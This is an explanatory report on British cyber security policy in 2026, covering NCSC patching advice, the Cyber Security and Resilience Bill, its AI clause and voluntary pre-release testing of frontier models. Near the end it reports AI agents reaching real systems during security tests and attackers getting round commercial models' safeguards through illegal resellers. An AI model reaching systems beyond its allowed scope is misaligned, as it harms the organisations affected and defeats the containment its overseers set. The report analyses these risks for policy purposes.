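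The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours, which is much harder than meeting the 14-day limit for fixing serious flaws under Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate for basic security. An organisation could therefore hold the certificate and still patch far more slowly than the NCSC wants. Before installing an update, a hospital may need to check that it will not disable its scanners. The NCSC accepts that little of its advice is new. The main change is the short deadline, which organisations with few IT staff will find the hardest part to follow.

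These lists give less space to knowing one's suppliers, although much of the other advice depends on it. A company cannot quickly patch software it does not know it has, or disconnect a supplier whose access it has forgotten. Mishcon de Reya similarly says that AI for cyber defence has limited value to organisations that do not understand their own systems, data flows and dependencies.

The NCSC warned readers not to take the December results as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It also wrote that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise "a proportion" of British company networks, particularly those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard used for essential services. "Possible" is not on the probability yardstick, and "a proportion" could be 2% or 60%. Its most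 useful statement for planning is that models anyone can download will likely have similar abilities during 2027. It added that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

### Using AI for defence

The NCSC and the Institute have also advised organisations on using AI for their own cyber defence. The Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post on three uses: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The risk rises roughly in that order, because a mistaken automated response can disrupt a live system, as Chismon warned.

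The government has made the most progress with the safest of the three. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. He did not say how serious the vulnerabilities were, which averaged about two and a half per collection. He announced an "urgent extension" of the work. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes related tests of frontier models by a centre that the NCSC and DSIT run together.

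Ministers have asked, but not required, private companies to do more. In September, DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) invited businesses to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge. A National Cyber Action Plan, which Narayan said would include a "national call to action", was still overdue in mid-November.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 are the main cyber security law for essential services such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. They also cover cloud computing and some other online services. On 12 November 2025, the government introduced a bill to extend them, according to DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill was still before Parliament at the end of November 2026. MPs had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the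 Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December.

#### Who is covered

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the text as introduced, would add four main groups:

- **Data centres** with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner.
- **Managed service providers**, which run other organisations' IT. An intruder who breaks into one may be able to reach all its clients.
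- **Large load controllers**, which remotely manage the electricity use of many appliances, such as car chargers.
- **Critical suppliers**, which regulators would designate individually because a failure could seriously disrupt an essential service.

Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill would cover a company based abroad if it provides the relevant services in the UK. The law firm also notes that the Bill covers fewer kinds of organisation than the equivalent EU law, NIS2, and is less specific about the security measures organisations must take.

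The government says this narrow scope is deliberate. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, a minister told MPs that the Bill concentrates on services whose failure would pose an "imminent threat to life". By that test, the Bill would still not cover retailers such as M&S and the Co-op, despite the attacks on them in 2025.

Most of the public sector would also remain outside the Bill, which is harder to defend because many public services are essential and poorly protected. A senior official in the Government Cyber Unit told the Lords' National Resilience Committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee said the Bill would set a useful baseline but that "its scope is limited", and urged ministers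 to widen it. Written evidence published by UK Parliament proposed requiring reports to Parliament on public bodies' cyber resilience, without regulating those bodies directly.

#### What organisations must report

An organisation covered by the Bill would have to report a serious incident in two stages, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026):

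1. **Within 24 hours** of learning of the incident, it would name itself, the affected service and the incident.
2. **Within 72 hours**, it would send a fuller report on the nature of the incident and its actual or possible effects, as far as it knows them.

Both the regulator and the NCSC would receive these notifications. Data centres, managed service providers and the online services covered by the rules would then have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed and tell them what had happened.

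These messages may be hard to tell from phishing, since a genuine warning might also ask customers to change a password. In a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email services, 46% of 1,000 British adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Before an incident happens, companies would do well to set up a trusted way of contacting customers.

The most important change is a broader definition of an incident, under which organisations would have to report significant breaches of their systems' security even if the service had not been interrupted. For example, a power company would have to report an intruder stealing passwords even if the electricity supply was unaffected. The government also widened the kinds of compromised data that organisations must consider when deciding whether to report, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

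More complete reports would help give the NCSC's forecasts the baseline they currently lack. The reports would not necessarily show whether attackers had used AI, because victims often cannot tell.

#### Penalties and timing

The Bill as introduced set the maximum fine for serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For lesser breaches it was £10 million or 2%. A company with a turnover of £1 billion could therefore be fined up to £40 million for a serious breach, and a company with a turnover below £425 million could be fined up to £17 million.

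The NCSC's advice is not law, but it could matter in these cases. The 2018 regulations require "appropriate and proportionate" security, and a regulator deciding whether an operator had met that standard could reasonably ask why it had ignored a public warning to patch within hours. ADS Group's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations* counts 12 regulators that would enforce the regime, so they may not all interpret the standard the same way. The regulators would be able to recover their costs.

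The law would take effect in phases after royal assent. Compliance Hub, a website for compliance staff, expected the main duties to apply only from about 2028, after ministers had consulted on detailed regulations. If the NCSC is right about open-weight models, attackers could have the abilities seen in the December tests for a year before the new duties begin. In 2027, organisations will have to rely on advice and the 2018 rules.

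#### How AI entered the Bill

The Bill had no duties specific to AI when ministers introduced it. On 5 February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, proposed an amendment under which incident reports would state whether a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system was involved, even if staff had prevented any harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Eight months later, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how such "near misses" could be reported, so ministers had accepted at least part of the idea.

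Some proposals went much further. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) describes an August list of amendments, one of which would require regulated AI services to prove that they could not carry out or support attacks on critical infrastructure. No developer of a capable general-purpose model could honestly prove this, because a model that can find flaws to fix them can also find them for an attacker, and safeguards are not reliable enough to rule that out.

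The government tabled its own clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Ministers would set the details in regulations after consulting industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the same clause much more broadly, arguing that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. If an energy company built a service on an AI model, for example, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier. Smith also objected that the clause had arrived too late for proper scrutiny.

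Both descriptions may be accurate, because a broad power can have a modest stated purpose. The clause's reach will depend on the regulations and on whether any regulator designates an AI developer. Designation might also have little practical effect. According to the written evidence to Parliament, the original Bill let regulators designate critical suppliers without giving those suppliers any basic security duties.

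### The promised law on frontier AI developers

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to legislate. By early 2025 MPs were asking what had happened to the bill. Narayan's October 2026 statement listed in detail what the government was doing about AI risk but did not mention a bill. The October clause is the closest substitute so far, but it would regulate developers only through a law about essential services.

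Ministers have also considered emergency powers. Howse reported on 4 September that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers wanted a power to shut down dangerous systems, which the press called an "AI kill switch", and that some in the industry thought Britain also needed to rely less on foreign technology. A British order could cut off a service to British customers, but it could not stop a model running on servers abroad or delete copies that people had already downloaded. Narayan's October statement did not include such a power.

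The Institute's access to models before release also remains voluntary. Narayan said that ministers had worked with AI companies and the US government "to retain access", in talks at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. Ministers would probably not have needed weeks of talks if they could have demanded access by law. The talks succeeded, and the Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October.

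### Who must act

| Measure | Who acts | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice and European standard on AI security | Developers and organisations that run AI systems | No, unless a contract requires it |
| Five Eyes and NCSC advice, 2026 | All organisations | No |
| Cyber Resilience Pledge | Businesses that sign it | No |
| AI search for flaws in government code | Government departments | No; government programme |
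| 2018 regulations | Operators of essential services and some online services | Yes |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The same, plus data centres, managed service providers, large load controllers and critical suppliers | Not yet; main duties expected about 2028 |
| AI clause of October 2026 | Regulated organisations, and possibly AI developers that supply them | Not yet; depends on later regulations |
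| Testing before release | Frontier AI developers | No |
| Law on frontier AI developers | – | No bill introduced |

The table leaves out the law on child sexual abuse, which makes it a crime to supply an AI model optimised to make abuse images. That law applies to a few deliberately harmful products, not to general-purpose models that are good at hacking.

### Whether the burden falls on the right people

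The table supports the complaint that Britain puts the burden on defenders. A water company already has legal duties and would have more under the Bill, while the developer of an AI model capable of attacking it has no legal duty to let the government test the model before release. The Bill also places no general duty on companies that write insecure software, although the water company has to install their fixes.

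Baroness Lloyd, the cyber security minister, rejected calls from peers to bring AI vendors into the Bill, arguing that regulating them would not stop hostile groups from misusing AI, according to ThreatCluster's *Theregister UK Cyber Bill Excludes AI Vendors Amid Rising Concerns*. She preferred voluntary safeguards and support for the Institute's testing. The October clause may have softened the government's position slightly, since it could apply indirectly to some developers.

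Lloyd's argument is strong for open-weight models. Many attackers in autumn 2026 used cheap ones they could run themselves. A British law would not remove those from anyone's computer, whereas better defences work whichever model an attacker uses.

The argument is weaker for closed models. Some of the same attackers bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers, and only the developers can find and close those accounts. Defenders also depend on closed models' safeguards during the months before open-weight models catch up. A legal duty to maintain those safeguards would help give organisations time to patch their systems, though it could not prevent all misuse.

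Lloyd's reply does not deal with accidents such as those of summer 2026, when models reached real systems during security tests. Rules on how developers contain their agents could reduce that risk, even if they had no effect on criminals. Narayan has acknowledged the danger and is planning how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm, but this planning does not require developers to prevent it.

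#### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary access point out that Britain depends on foreign models. Defenders need the best ones as soon as possible, and a company that finds British rules troublesome can release its products elsewhere first. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU regulates AI more heavily, so the difference is some evidence that regulation causes delay. But the gap is only four percentage points, and Britain had delays without a frontier AI law, so other causes must matter too.

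Tests can also be better when companies cooperate voluntarily than when the law compels them. The Institute tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards against hacking disabled, which required the company's help. A company acting under a legal order might do no more than hand over the model.

A company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, which is most likely when the results are bad. Narayan told Parliament that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own models, but the government still needs their permission to check. A law could guarantee basic access and leave more detailed cooperation to voluntary agreements.

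A British law could require American companies to submit AI models for testing before selling them in Britain, but it could not make the US government allow their export. Mishcon de Reya reported that the United States placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June.
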